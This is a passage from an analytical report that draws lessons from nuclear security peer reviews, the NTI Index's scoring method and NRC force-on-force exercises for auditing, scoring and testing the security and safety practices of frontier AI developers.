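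For now, an assessor who wants an outside standard would do best to use RAND's levels to judge the protection of weights, the Code to judge the contents of a framework, and the developer's own framework to judge whether the developer has kept its promises. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar combination, in which auditors compare a company with its stated policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. Best practice is the weakest of these benchmarks because even the best practice in the industry may be inadequate.

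### How much an audit can establish

A standard defines what the auditor looks for, but how much confidence the result deserves depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by the confidence they justify. They grade the audit, not the company, so a developer could do badly in a very thorough audit.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the result can support | Where practice stood in January 2026 |
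|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A particular system, for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Conclusions about that system, if the company's information is sound | The best current practice; the proposed baseline for frontier developers generally |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, with more access to non-public information | Conclusions about the company that depend less on its own statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
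| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Stronger conclusions that rest on fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with continuous verification | Confidence that the company has not deceived the auditor in any significant way | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels of assurance require more access. An auditor needs governance records and staff interviews to draw conclusions about the whole company. To rule out deception, the auditor must be able to check the company's claims against evidence that the company did not prepare. For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving access to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise material that the company cannot share directly, which would shift some of the auditor's trust from the company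 to the AI system.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most at present. An AAL-1 audit may establish that one version of a model refuses certain requests, but not much about a more capable model that the company uses only internally, or about who overruled whom before a launch.

An IPPAS mission would be difficult to place on this scale. It covers a whole national system, a broader scope than AAL-1, but the host decides what sensitive information to provide, so its conclusions rank nearer the bottom. IPPAS teams can accept this limit because they assume that the host wants to be protected. An AI auditor often cannot, because the company may have made some of the decisions under review, such as releasing a model before the tests are finished, in its own commercial interest.

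### Finding reviewers who know the work

IPPAS recruits people who do the same job in another country. A senior adviser at the US nuclear regulator led the ten-person team that reviewed Canada, which included experts from Australia, Finland, Lithuania and Romania. A follow-up mission to Switzerland had eight experts led by the head of nuclear security at the Spanish regulator, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

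The countries that host missions also supply reviewers. CNSC's *International Atomic Energy Agency mission concludes that Canada has a mature...* (2016) reports that 12 Canadian experts had taken part in 31 missions elsewhere by 2016. Reviewers bring home what they learn, so the service trains its own members. Reviewers who expect a mission to their own country may also soften their criticism. Nobody has shown that they do, but it would be hard to show because most of the reports are confidential.

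In 2016 Nilsson and colleagues found that the system had no clear criteria for choosing experts and no certification, although the IAEA had begun training courses for potential team members two years earlier. They estimated that regular reviews for all the countries that needed them would take about 20 missions a year, compared with an average of 3.6 until then. The pool of qualified people was far too small for that. AI has a similar shortage, and the Frontier Model Forum says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

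The closest peers of an AI developer's security staff work for its competitors. They know how to protect a large computing cluster and would notice if the host described a control that could not work. But they might also see unreleased models, training methods or launch plans, which are much of what the host has to sell. A Spanish regulator who visits a Swiss power plant, by contrast, learns nothing that Spain could use to win Swiss customers. The World Association of Nuclear Operators organises safety reviews by staff from other plants, but many of those plants sell electricity in separate markets, so they lose little by being open with each other.

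Antitrust law adds another difficulty, because it limits when competitors can exchange commercially sensitive information or agree to hold back products. If reviewers from three developers advise a fourth to delay a launch, and it does, the advice might look like collusion even if everyone was acting for safety reasons. The risk is lower for a review that covers only security. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

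A limited form of peer review looks workable. Under a neutral organiser, reviewers from other developers could examine how a developer protects its model weights without seeing its training methods or release schedule. Some of the reviewers could be former employees, or security staff from banks or cloud companies. I would not extend the review to whether a model is safe to release, because competitors have too direct an interest in the answer.

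Non-profit evaluators, paid auditors and government institutes can review what competitors should not. Non-profits such as METR have relevant technical skill and no product to sell, but they depend on donors for money and on developers for access. Paid auditors could grow faster because clients would fund them, but they may be lenient with the clients who pay them. Government institutes do not need the developer's money, and their staff can work with classified information, for instance about weapons. However, a government that wants its AI industry to win may not want its institute to delay a launch.

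### Who pays, who chooses and who can dismiss

The IAEA selects the experts for an IPPAS mission. The host receives their short CVs beforehand and must approve them, so it can reject someone but can't hire whichever reviewers it likes. The host also provides local transport, meeting rooms and any interpretation, but the reviewers go back to jobs that don't depend on its opinion of them.

A developer usually has more power over its assessors. It typically grants access through a contract whose terms the public rarely sees. When the developer also pays the fee, an assessor who writes a harsh report may lose the next contract and other clients who hear about the report.

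There is good experimental evidence that auditors' independence matters, though it comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Measuring emissions is also easier than judging whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, so someone auditing an AI company could more easily slant a report without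 anyone noticing.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would be the nearest equivalent to the Gujarat pool. An independent body could then assign the auditors.

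Dismissal gets less attention than payment, but it may matter more for embedded evaluators. Someone who works inside a company for months needs a pass, a login and cooperative colleagues, and the company can withdraw all of these without formally ending the contract. Financial auditing offers a partial remedy. An American listed company that dismisses its auditor must disclose this publicly, along with any recent disagreements over the accounts. A similar rule for AI would have to cover loss of access as well as dismissal, because a company could otherwise avoid disclosure by restricting the evaluator's access without ending the contract. The evaluator should also be able to publish its own version of what happened.

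### Starting before the standard is settled

IPPAS offers some support for starting reviews early. The first missions took place in 1996, three years before the IAEA published guidelines for them. Teams first reviewed the security of radioactive sources in 2007, in Ghana, and further missions in countries such as Georgia and Singapore gave the IAEA practical experience to draw on for the module it formally added in 2014. A team also reviewed computer security in the United Kingdom in 2011, a year before the IAEA added a module on it.

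That history is less encouraging than it looks. The early teams had no manual for reviewers, but from the beginning they had the Convention and INFCIRC/225, which described adequate protection in terms governments had already accepted. AI reviewers would often have neither a manual nor an accepted description of adequate protection.

Without such a description, reviewers tend to compare a company with its peers, and whatever most companies do becomes the standard. The IAEA's list of good practices shows how this can happen even in a mature system. Its 100 entries include a pack of playing cards with security tips, and few mention any result. One that does is a policy of isolating a plant's operating network from outside traffic, after which malware on the more sensitive network demonstrably decreased. The other practices may be equally sound, but a reader who copies them is mostly relying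 on the reviewers' approval.

Brundage and colleagues argue that without meaningful standards, audits could become a box-ticking exercise. This seems right for audits, since outsiders will read the result as a verdict. A peer review that gives advice can begin sooner, because a developer can fix a weakness such as an unlocked door before there is an international standard. The reviewers would have to withhold any overall verdict and name the source of each finding: a law, RAND's security levels, the company's own promise, or their professional opinion. Findings that rest only on opinion but recur at different companies would be the obvious material for a first draft of the missing standard.

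## Turning documents and questionnaires into a score

Unlike a peer review, a ranking needs an overall verdict on every country. NTI's researchers reduce each country's laws, treaty memberships and official replies to a single number by answering dozens of small questions, giving points for the answers and adding them up. AI scorecards work in much the same way, so people who build or read them can learn from NTI's choices and from the complaints about those choices.

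### From yes-or-no questions to a number out of 100

According to NTI's 2023 methodology, the theft ranking used 74 questions, or subindicators. The researchers framed these as yes-or-no questions where they could, so that another team working from the same documents would probably reach the same scores. For example, a country got 1 point if it required its nuclear facilities to have protection against cyberattack, and 0 if it didn't. Other questions had longer scales. On the number of nuclear sites, a country with one site got 3 points and a country with 100 or more got 0.

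The researchers group related questions into 21 indicators. For each indicator, they add up a country's points, divide by the maximum and multiply by 100. On-site physical protection, for instance, had four questions worth up to 5 points in total. Mandatory protection, on-site reviews and a design basis threat were worth one point each, and tests and assessments were worth two. A country with everything except the tests and assessments would get 3 out of 5, or 60.

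The indicators then feed into five categories, each with its own score from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = w_1C_1 + w_2C_2 + w_3C_3 + w_4C_4 + w_5C_5$$

Each C is a category score, and each w is that category's weight. The weights add up to 1, and NTI bases them on advice from an international panel of experts.

The 2026 edition keeps the same five categories, according to NTI:

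- Quantities and sites: how much material a country has, in how many places, and whether the stockpile is growing.
- Security and control measures: rules on guards, accounting for material, staff vetting and cybersecurity.
- Global norms: treaties, voluntary commitments and openness towards other countries.
- Domestic commitments and capacity: whether the country has put its promises into law and has an independent regulator.
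- Risk environment: political instability, corruption, armed conflict and terrorism.

The sabotage ranking uses all five in modified form. The ranking of 154 countries with little or no weapons-usable material uses only the last three, so it doesn't measure how well any site is protected.

The first category measures how difficult a country's task is, and the second measures how seriously the country takes it. Combining them can produce odd results. In the first edition, in 2012, the United States tied with Belgium for 13th place, and Security Magazine reported that it would have come second but for its large number of nuclear sites. Both placings are defensible. More sites give thieves more targets, which supports the lower placing, but a regulator that wants to know whether American rules are good would learn more from the higher one.

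A question's effect on the score depends on how questions are grouped into indicators, as well as on the weights. In 2023, the question about armed response was worth 1 of the 8 points in its indicator. The question about an independent regulator was the only one in its indicator, so the answer set that indicator to either 0 or 100.

The scoring also rewards countries for inviting reviewers. The 2023 researchers gave up to 5 points for IPPAS missions, out of 18 for the indicator on international assurances. A country earned 1 point for showing that it intended to host a mission, for instance by holding a preparatory workshop. It earned 2 for ever having hosted one, 3 if the mission was in the past five years, 4 if it had also published a summary, and 5 for publishing the full report. Under those rules, Pakistan's 2024 workshop was worth 1 point. The mission began about two weeks after the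 2026 edition came out, so it can count only in the next one.

### When a government says nothing

The researchers start with public sources such as laws, official reports and news stories. NTI also lists expert interviews as a source. The researchers then send preliminary scores to the governments they scored. Officials can agree with each score or propose a different one and explain why. In the 2023 round, NTI contacted 49 countries and areas and gave them three and a half months to respond.

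Only 26 countries replied. They included 10 of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, and the United Kingdom was the only country with nuclear weapons to reply. The United States, Russia, China, France, India and Pakistan did not.

This step corrects errors, because researchers can miss a regulation and cannot read a classified one. It probably also raises scores more often than it lowers them, since officials have an obvious reason to point out errors that lowered their score and little reason to point out errors that raised it.

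If a secretive country doesn't reply, the researchers use a substitute measure or give it a 0. Where the army guards nuclear material, for example, they used the sophistication of the country's military operations. This is a big assumption, because an army can be good at fighting wars and careless about who has access to the material it guards.

NTI defends the zeros by arguing that secrecy reduces other countries' confidence and so deserves a low score. That is a reasonable argument for marking down secrecy, but it means the score reflects disclosure as well as security. A country with strict secret rules can get the same 0 as a country with no rules, even though nuclear material would be much harder to steal from the first.

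### Comparing one edition with the next

NTI revises its questions for every edition. To keep the results comparable, the researchers rescore earlier editions under the new rules, using the information that would have been available at the time. If a government joined an international pledge on insider threats in 2017, for instance, and the pledge became a separate question in 2023, the researchers gave the country the point for 2018 and 2020 too. They also correct old mistakes. Where they could not establish whether a rule had existed in an earlier year, they sometimes made what they call reasonable assumptions.

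As a result, a country's score in an old report may differ from its current score for the same year. NTI tells readers to measure change using only the rescored figures.

NTI substantially revised the index for 2026. It rewrote the cybersecurity questions and added questions on reprocessing and on commitments to protect nuclear facilities in wartime. Researchers now map how close armed conflict and violent demonstrations are to nuclear facilities. The 2026 edition is also the first to give extra credit for rules that mandate regular testing.

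Without such revisions, questions go out of date. The 2023 edition still gave a point for membership of the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, a forum founded by the United States and Russia that had paused after Russia invaded Ukraine (NTI, 2026). This affected only one point, but AI policies and institutions change faster than nuclear ones, so a scorecard for AI developers could contain many outdated questions within a year.

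### What an input can show

Individual answers are often more informative than the total. NTI counts 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities:

| Requirement in national rules | Countries and areas that have it, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear sites must have a cybersecurity assessment every year | 12 |
| Staff must report suspicious activity | 26 |
| On-site guards and outside forces must hold joint exercises | 33 |
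| They must hold these exercises every year | 21 |

These input-based indicators are good at finding gaps. If no rule makes staff report a colleague who is behaving strangely, reporting depends on how well each site is managed. Closing the gap also costs little, because a government can write the rule without building anything. Even so, progress has been slow. No country has added a requirement for joint exercises since 2023, and only Finland and Switzerland have made them annual.

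The figures are weaker evidence of what happens at the sites, which is easy to forget. NTI itself writes in a heading that 33 countries and areas "conduct" joint exercises, while the text below discusses how many require them. NTI lists France among the countries without a requirement, but French guards and police may well train together anyway. In a country with the requirement, an exercise could consist of a meeting and a signature.

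NTI also cites the 2014 sabotage of the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, which caused roughly €30 million of damage. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but could not find enough evidence to charge anyone. NTI takes this as a sign that staff reporting was inadequate, which is possible, but perhaps nobody saw anything. The case is good evidence that insiders are dangerous, but a reporting rule might not have caught this one.

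### An early warning from the United States

The American score fell by a record 10 points, mostly because of one input, the weakened independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NTI also cites the suspension of international cooperation, but it does not cite a theft or a guard force that failed a test.

*How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) describes how President Trump fired a Democratic commissioner, gave some of the NRC's authority to the Department of Energy, made all its draft rules subject to White House review and later replaced the chair. According to SBS, the government's cost-cutting office also removed about a tenth of the NRC's staff.

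The commissioner's departure had no immediate effect on the fences and cameras at American nuclear plants. Any damage will come later. A commission that needs White House approval may drop an expensive security rule that the industry dislikes, or a smaller staff may inspect less often. Operators would then spend less on security, and eventually someone might exploit the weakness. NTI is right to record the departure, because an index that changed only after someone had done so would be useless as a warning.

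The 10 points may mean less than they seem to, though, because most American weapons-usable material belongs to the weapons programme, which the Department of Energy oversees itself. The NRC mainly regulates civilian sites, including power reactors and a few plants that handle highly enriched uranium. Its loss of independence therefore seems more relevant to sabotage at power plants than to the theft of bomb material, which the headline score covers.

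A yes-or-no question also cannot show a partial recovery. At a hearing in May 2026, one senator said that the NRC's independence was still under threat but that some of the turbulence had subsided, and noted that the commission had all its members again (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). Under the 2023 scoring, a regulator got 1 or 0, with no intermediate score for one that had lost some of its independence.

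NTI attributes Russia's 7-point fall mainly to the suspension of international cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material. SBS puts the additional material at about 4,000 kilograms since 2023, enough for more than 300 weapons. Russia's score therefore fell partly because there is more material to steal, while the American score fell mainly because of who supervises the people guarding the material. The total scores alone don't show this difference.

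Some inputs could give the same kind of early warning about AI developers, such as whether the head of security can block a release, whom that person reports to, and whether outside evaluators still have the access they had last year. Removing a veto doesn't immediately make a company's models more dangerous, but it may change the next difficult decision. For example, an assessor should have recorded Anthropic's narrowing of its ASL-3 standard immediately. To notice such changes, somebody has to keep old versions of the documents and compare them line by line, which is tedious but doesn't require the company's cooperation.

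### Three ways of scoring AI developers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. SaferAI rates only their safety frameworks, and Lily Stelling and colleagues published the ratings in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025), by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, measures only how much companies disclose.

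| Rating | What the raters look at | How they score it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI index, July 2026 | The safety practices of nine companies | Seven reviewers grade the evidence on 37 indicators | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 |
| SaferAI framework rating | The text of 12 safety frameworks | Raters mark each text against 65 criteria | Median of 18 per cent |
| Transparency Index, December 2025 | What 13 companies disclose about their models | Researchers answer 100 yes-or-no questions | Average just over 40 out of 100 |

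FLI's staff collect the evidence and outside reviewers turn it into grades, which FLI averages. On the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4, Anthropic's 2.66 is just below a B minus and Google DeepMind's 2.01 is a C. FLI also sends the companies a questionnaire about matters they rarely make public, such as whistleblowing policies and the internal use of models. Companies don't have to answer it, and some didn't in 2025, which FLI acknowledges as a limitation. A company that answers gives the reviewers more evidence they can reward, but outsiders usually can't check the answers.

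Small differences in these averages mean very little. If all seven reviewers count equally, one reviewer who marks a company a grade higher throughout raises its score by about 0.14 points. A two-grade increase from one reviewer would lift Google DeepMind from 2.01 to about 2.30, just ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is more robust, since closing it would take a change of more than four grades from one reviewer, or smaller changes from several.

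The same caution applies to changes over time. In December 2025, FLI gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08. All three scores were slightly lower in July 2026, but by then FLI had changed from 35 indicators to 37 and from eight reviewers to seven. Unless the new panel regrades the old evidence, nobody can tell whether the companies got worse or the reviewers got stricter. NTI's rescoring is tedious and expensive, but it lets readers tell the difference. FLI could do something similar by having each new panel regrade a few files from the previous edition.

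Stelling and colleagues used risk management principles from other dangerous industries, so the companies did not set their own standard. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and deals with risks, and how it governs that process. The researchers found that companies generally failed to set quantitative risk tolerances, such as a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe, or to specify what results would make them pause development.

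The most useful figure in their study is the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best mark any of the 12 companies earned on each criterion. That framework scored 54 per cent. A company at the median could therefore roughly triple its score by adopting what its competitors already do, but even the combined framework meets only about half of the standard. This is more informative than a rank, because a company that leads a weak field might conclude from its rank alone that it has no more to do.

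All these percentages are scores for written documents. A company that scored 18 per cent may have good practices it hasn't written down, and a company could raise its score towards 54 per cent by copying paragraphs its staff never read.

The Transparency Index is the easiest to interpret because the researchers say they measure disclosure, and disclosure is what they count. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. These scores don't show that IBM's models are twice as safe as Anthropic's. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40, but the researchers changed the questions and the list of companies in between, so the fall alone does not show that the industry became more secretive.

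### How the weights can decide the winner

The order of a ranking can depend on the weights alone. For example, two hypothetical developers, A and B, might each be scored out of 100 on their documents, on what assessors found on site, and on how well their protection worked in tests.

| | Documents | Site findings | Tests | Total with weights of 50/30/20 | Total with weights of 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
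| Developer A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 69 | 51 |
| Developer B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 59 | 68 |

Developer A has excellent policies but poor protection. If documents get half the weight, A scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 69 and beats B by 10 points. If tests get half the weight instead, B wins by 17 points, even though neither company has done anything differently.

The site findings are equal, so they cannot affect the order. A leads by 40 on documents and B leads by 50 on tests, so A ranks first only if documents get more than 1.25 times the weight of tests. Choosing equal weights also affects the order, since it puts B ahead by 63 to 60.

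Leaving something out is also a weighting decision. An outside assessor normally has no test results, and so gives tests a weight of zero. If the other two components keep their proportions of 50 to 30, A, the company with the weaker protection, scores 79 and B scores 54. Readers of the published ranking would see no sign of a problem.

A weighted sum also lets a strength make up for a weakness, which is often wrong for security. Good staff training doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model weights through an unguarded connection. One alternative is to report each company's lowest score (30 for A and 50 for B) next to its total. Another is to cap the overall score at 50 for any company that fails its tests, however good its documents are. These rules also involve judgement, and the lowest score depends on a single measurement that could be wrong, but they keep a dangerous gap visible.

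Before publishing, an assessor can check how much the ranking depends on the weights. The simplest way is to recalculate it with several sets of weights that reasonable experts might choose. If one developer scores at least as well as another on every component and better on some, no positive weights will reverse their order. If the order changes easily, as it does with A and B, the assessor should publish the component scores without ranking the two.

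### Complaints about thresholds, weights and bias

Commentators in India and Pakistan have objected to NTI's thresholds and weights, and to what they see as a Western bias. Each objection has some merit, though the commentators also have a motive to object, since low scores embarrass both countries. In 2012, Pakistan was among the bottom three, along with North Korea and Iran.

The best-known threshold is the one kilogram of weapons-usable material that puts a country in the main theft ranking. This is far less than anyone needs for a bomb, and it puts a country with a few kilograms of reactor fuel in the same list as the United States and Russia, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. The quantity scale, which runs from 0 to 8, partly accounts for this difference. NTI also admits that some states may hold grams in several places that add up to more than a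 kilogram, but it groups them with the states that have none because it relies on public information. These are fair criticisms, but any threshold would produce awkward cases, and they don't point to an obviously better one.

The objection to the weights is harder to answer. Security Today's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012) reported that the first Index highlighted the lack of global consensus about which steps matter most. If specialists disagree about this, a panel's weights are an informed opinion, and another panel might choose different ones. NTI responds by publishing the whole model as a spreadsheet in which anyone can change the weights, so an Indian critic can show how different weights would affect India's position. This is a good answer for specialists, but newspaper readers still see only the score that NTI's own panel produced.

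Some points are easier for rich countries to earn, which can bias the scores in their favor. In 2023, the researchers gave credit for paying into the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund, helping other countries with their security, and belonging to a partnership set up by the Group of Eight. They limited this bias by capping the indicator at 6 of 9 possible points, so a country could miss three points and still get full marks. The 14-member panel that advised on the 2026 edition included specialists from Argentina, Nigeria and South Korea and the director of an Indian research institute. The members served in a personal capacity, and their participation doesn't mean they endorse the result.

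The record American fall also makes it hard to believe that the index simply favours Western governments. Its questions could still have a subtler bias towards Western arrangements, such as published rules and a regulator independent of the government. NTI would presumably reply that these arrangements are good in any country, and it has a strong case on the regulator.

NTI reports that scores in its 2023 theft ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with national income per head and 0.89 with the World Bank's measure of regulatory quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. NTI presents the second figure as a sign that countries with better regulation tend to have better nuclear security. That may be true, but the correlation is high partly because the Index itself includes scores for effective governance and corruption. One could predict a country's nuclear score fairly well from the World Bank's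 measure alone, so the Index is most informative about countries where that prediction is wrong.

AI scorecards need the same check. Their publishers could compare the scores with a simple measure, such as the number of pages each company publishes about safety. If the two matched closely, the scorecard would mostly be measuring the size of each company's policy team.

### Disclosure and judgement in AI scorecards

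The most common complaint about AI scorecards is that they treat disclosure as safety. A company earns marks for publishing its test results, but few or none for running better tests and keeping the results private. NTI raises the same issue by giving secretive governments zeros, and the same defence applies. Outsiders have no good reason to trust a claim they can't check, and a low mark gives the company a reason to publish.

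The defence works as long as the score is labelled as a measure of disclosure, because failing to find evidence that a company does something doesn't show that the company is unsafe. A scorecard can keep disclosure and safety separate by allowing three answers (yes, no and unknown) where NTI generally allows two. It could then report both the share of questions that the raters could answer and the score on those questions. A secretive company would rightly get a low share, and readers would know not to rely on its score.

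A scorecard that gives a mark for every disclosure encourages AI companies to publish even details they have good reason to withhold. Nuclear indices mostly avoid this problem because governments lose little by publishing regulations. Raters of AI companies should accept some evidence in confidence, or at least not deduct marks when a company gives a specific and believable reason for withholding it.

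Grades that rest on judgement attract a different complaint, that the publisher's views can influence them. FLI's reviewers decide what earns a C, and FLI, which selects them, campaigns on AI risk. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Its main protection against bias is that the reviewers are outside experts. This helps, but someone still has to choose the experts and the indicators, and a publisher who thinks the industry is fine will probably not invite experts who think the whole industry is reckless, or the other way round.

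NTI's yes-or-no questions leave less room for such preferences, but they also capture less detail. A researcher can establish without much argument that a country requires cybersecurity at nuclear sites, but must then give the same point to a country with one vague sentence on the subject as to one with a demanding rulebook. This loss of detail would be serious for safety frameworks, since nearly every large developer now has one and they differ only in content. A good reviewer can see that a commitment to "consider appropriate measures" doesn't require the company to do anything.

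Raters can combine the two approaches by using yes-or-no questions for facts, such as whether a company has published a framework or named the person responsible for it, and graded judgement for quality. For the graded part, the publisher should have at least two people mark each item separately and print the spread of their marks as well as the average. Readers learn more about a company when seven reviewers all give it a C than when their grades run from A to F, which mainly shows that the reviewers disagree.

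### Which uses carry over

Listing gaps is the use that transfers best to AI developers. A government can see exactly what to do next from NTI's finding that only 12 of 50 countries and areas require annual cybersecurity assessments, and a developer can use Stelling and colleagues' criteria in the same way. Policy staff, regulators drafting rules and auditors deciding where to look first need such a list, but they don't need a total score.

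Tracking changes in inputs also transfers well to AI developers, provided that the assessor rescores earlier years. When a developer withdraws a commitment or loses its independent reviewers, outsiders have a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong. The assessor should report the change itself, with the old and new wording, because outsiders can't tell what to ask about from a score that drops from 2.31 to 2.28.

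Comparisons between companies are acceptable when the differences are large and remain when the weights change. Someone choosing between developers learns something useful from the fact that one has a detailed safety framework and the other has none, but learns little from scores of 2.28 and 2.01. A procurement rule that automatically favoured the higher of those scores would partly reward a company for which reviewers were chosen.

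A regulator should not use an input-based score to decide whether a developer may release a dangerous model or whether its weights are safe from theft. NTI's assumption about rules and sites holds at best on average, and the regulator is judging one particular developer. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, a single exception would also matter far more than it would among 50 countries and areas. For these decisions, the regulator needs evidence from the site, including tests in which someone tries to break in.

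## Testing whether protection works

A test in which someone tries to defeat the protection gives evidence that documents and interviews can't. NTI now gives countries credit for requiring such tests, but an assessor also needs to know the result and roughly how hard the test was. A site can pass because it is secure, because the attack was easy, or because someone told the guards what was coming.

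### From a single sensor to a mock attack

According to IAEA training slides, a performance test determines whether a site's protective measures work as designed, suit the threats it faces and perform as well as required. The slides cite the agency's recommendation that sites holding the most sensitive category of nuclear material test their protection every year.

The cheapest tests cover one component. A tester tries to get past a sensor many times and counts the alarms, or measures how long a door withstands the tools the expected attacker would carry. Draft IAEA guidance on evaluating physical protection recommends testing by day, by night and in different conditions, and testing every piece of protective equipment at least once a year. Repeated tests produce a probability of detection, an average delay and an average response time, which an assessor needs to judge whether the guards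 would arrive before the intruder finishes.

Analysts can then use the figures for each route to assess the whole site. For every route, they estimate the chance that the guards detect an intruder early enough to interrupt the attack. They rate the site by its most vulnerable route, so stronger protection on other routes does not raise the rating.

In a tabletop exercise, attackers and defenders talk through an attack using a map or model of the site. This is a cheap way to try many scenarios, but the players have to assume that the radios work and the guards follow the plan. A force-on-force exercise tests those assumptions by having a mock adversary team physically attack the site while guards try to stop it, with laser equipment to register the hits. The draft guidance also covers "blended" attacks, in which attackers tamper with the alarm or camera network before the physical attack begins.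 A site that tests its guards and its computers separately could miss weaknesses to this kind of attack.

### How the United States tests its power plants

The NRC runs force-on-force exercises at every American nuclear power plant on a three-year cycle. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the 2025 exercises. Inspectors first toured each site and ran tabletop drills. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. On a second visit, a mock adversary force carried out the attacks while a separate set of guards continued to protect the plant.

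The attackers try to reach and "destroy" a target set, the smallest combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. The NRC rates the exercise ineffective if they destroy the whole set, and marginal if they destroy only some of it before the guards stop them. It can also rate an exercise indeterminate, for example when the guards win by doing something not in the site's plan or their training.

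In 2025 the NRC carried out 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants and one at a fuel facility. They included 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Three more exercises were cancelled because of bad weather and a lapse in government funding. Between 2018 and 2025 there were eight ineffective exercises, never more than two in a year.

The NRC gave the findings from all eight its lowest grade, "very low" security significance. That is an odd label for an exercise in which the attackers disabled everything they needed to damage a reactor. The grade mainly means that the NRC will take no further action once the operator fixes the problem. An assessor who publishes severity grades should also state plainly what happened in each test.

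Results were much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them the guards failed to stop the mock attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security for the tests. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC's security rules. He estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of plants still fail each year. The NRC's own counts average one ineffective exercise a year, which is near the bottom of his range if it inspects about 18 sites annually. The improvement since the 1990s is probably real, although the exercises and the assumed attackers have also changed.

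NRC staff wrote in a February 2026 background paper that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in security plans. The staff had some interest in finding their own programme useful, but the failures support their claim, because the plants that failed had approved security plans and had already been inspected.

The NRC says it gives plants advance notice of force-on-force inspections for safety and logistical reasons, and so that they can organise two sets of guards. In 2004 the staff recommended 8 to 12 weeks' notice, because a longer period might give a less accurate picture of normal readiness. In 2015 the staff asked the commissioners to extend the period to between 9 and 15 months, mainly to make scheduling easier (Satorius, *Proposed Revision to the Notification Process for Force-on-Force Inspections*, 2015). A guard force with a year's notice has time to retrain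 and repair its equipment, so the exercise shows how well it can perform when prepared, rather than its normal readiness.

### Operators take over the exercises

The commissioners decided in April 2026 to hand the exercises over to the plants, and Safford sent the decision to the NRC's staff in *Staff Requirements* (2026). In the current cycle, which runs to 2028, operators will have a larger role in writing the scenarios. Each inspection will include one NRC-run exercise, down from two in 2025, and the NRC will describe the outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses. After that, the NRC will only observe one exercise, run by the operator. The commissioners went further than their staff, who had recommended two exercises per inspection and a larger role for operators, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

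In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the new exercises to professional wrestling. That is probably too harsh, since operators already run exercises every year and most would presumably rather find a weakness before a terrorist does. His point about conflicts of interest is stronger. The NRC staff's background paper lists three protections against them: an independent adversary force, standard laser equipment supplied by the NRC, and scenarios developed by the NRC. None of these applies when the NRC observes an operator's own exercise. An operator could make the exercise easier through a series of small, defensible choices, without anyone lying.

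The results will also become harder to interpret. If the number of ineffective exercises falls after 2028, outsiders won't know whether the guards have improved or the attacks have become easier.

### What IPPAS teams see of testing

IPPAS teams do not mount attacks of their own, though they may watch an exercise if the host agrees. The IAEA calls the missions "performance oriented", by which it means that reviewers accept different national approaches to protection, not that they measure how well the protection performs.

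A team can still learn a lot from tests that others have run by asking what the site tested, who wrote the scenarios, which tests it failed and what it changed afterwards. A site that has not failed a test in ten years has either very good guards or easy tests, and asking about the scenarios should show which is more likely. Reviewers of an AI developer could also start by asking to see the most recent internal test in which the attackers succeeded.

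### The guards who saw the answers

In an NRC-run exercise, some of the operator's staff see the scenarios before the guards face them, because they have to prepare the paperwork for the people who control the exercise. The test therefore depends on those staff keeping the scenarios secret. Scenarios leaked at Y-12, a US government plant in Tennessee that stores enriched uranium and makes parts for nuclear weapons.

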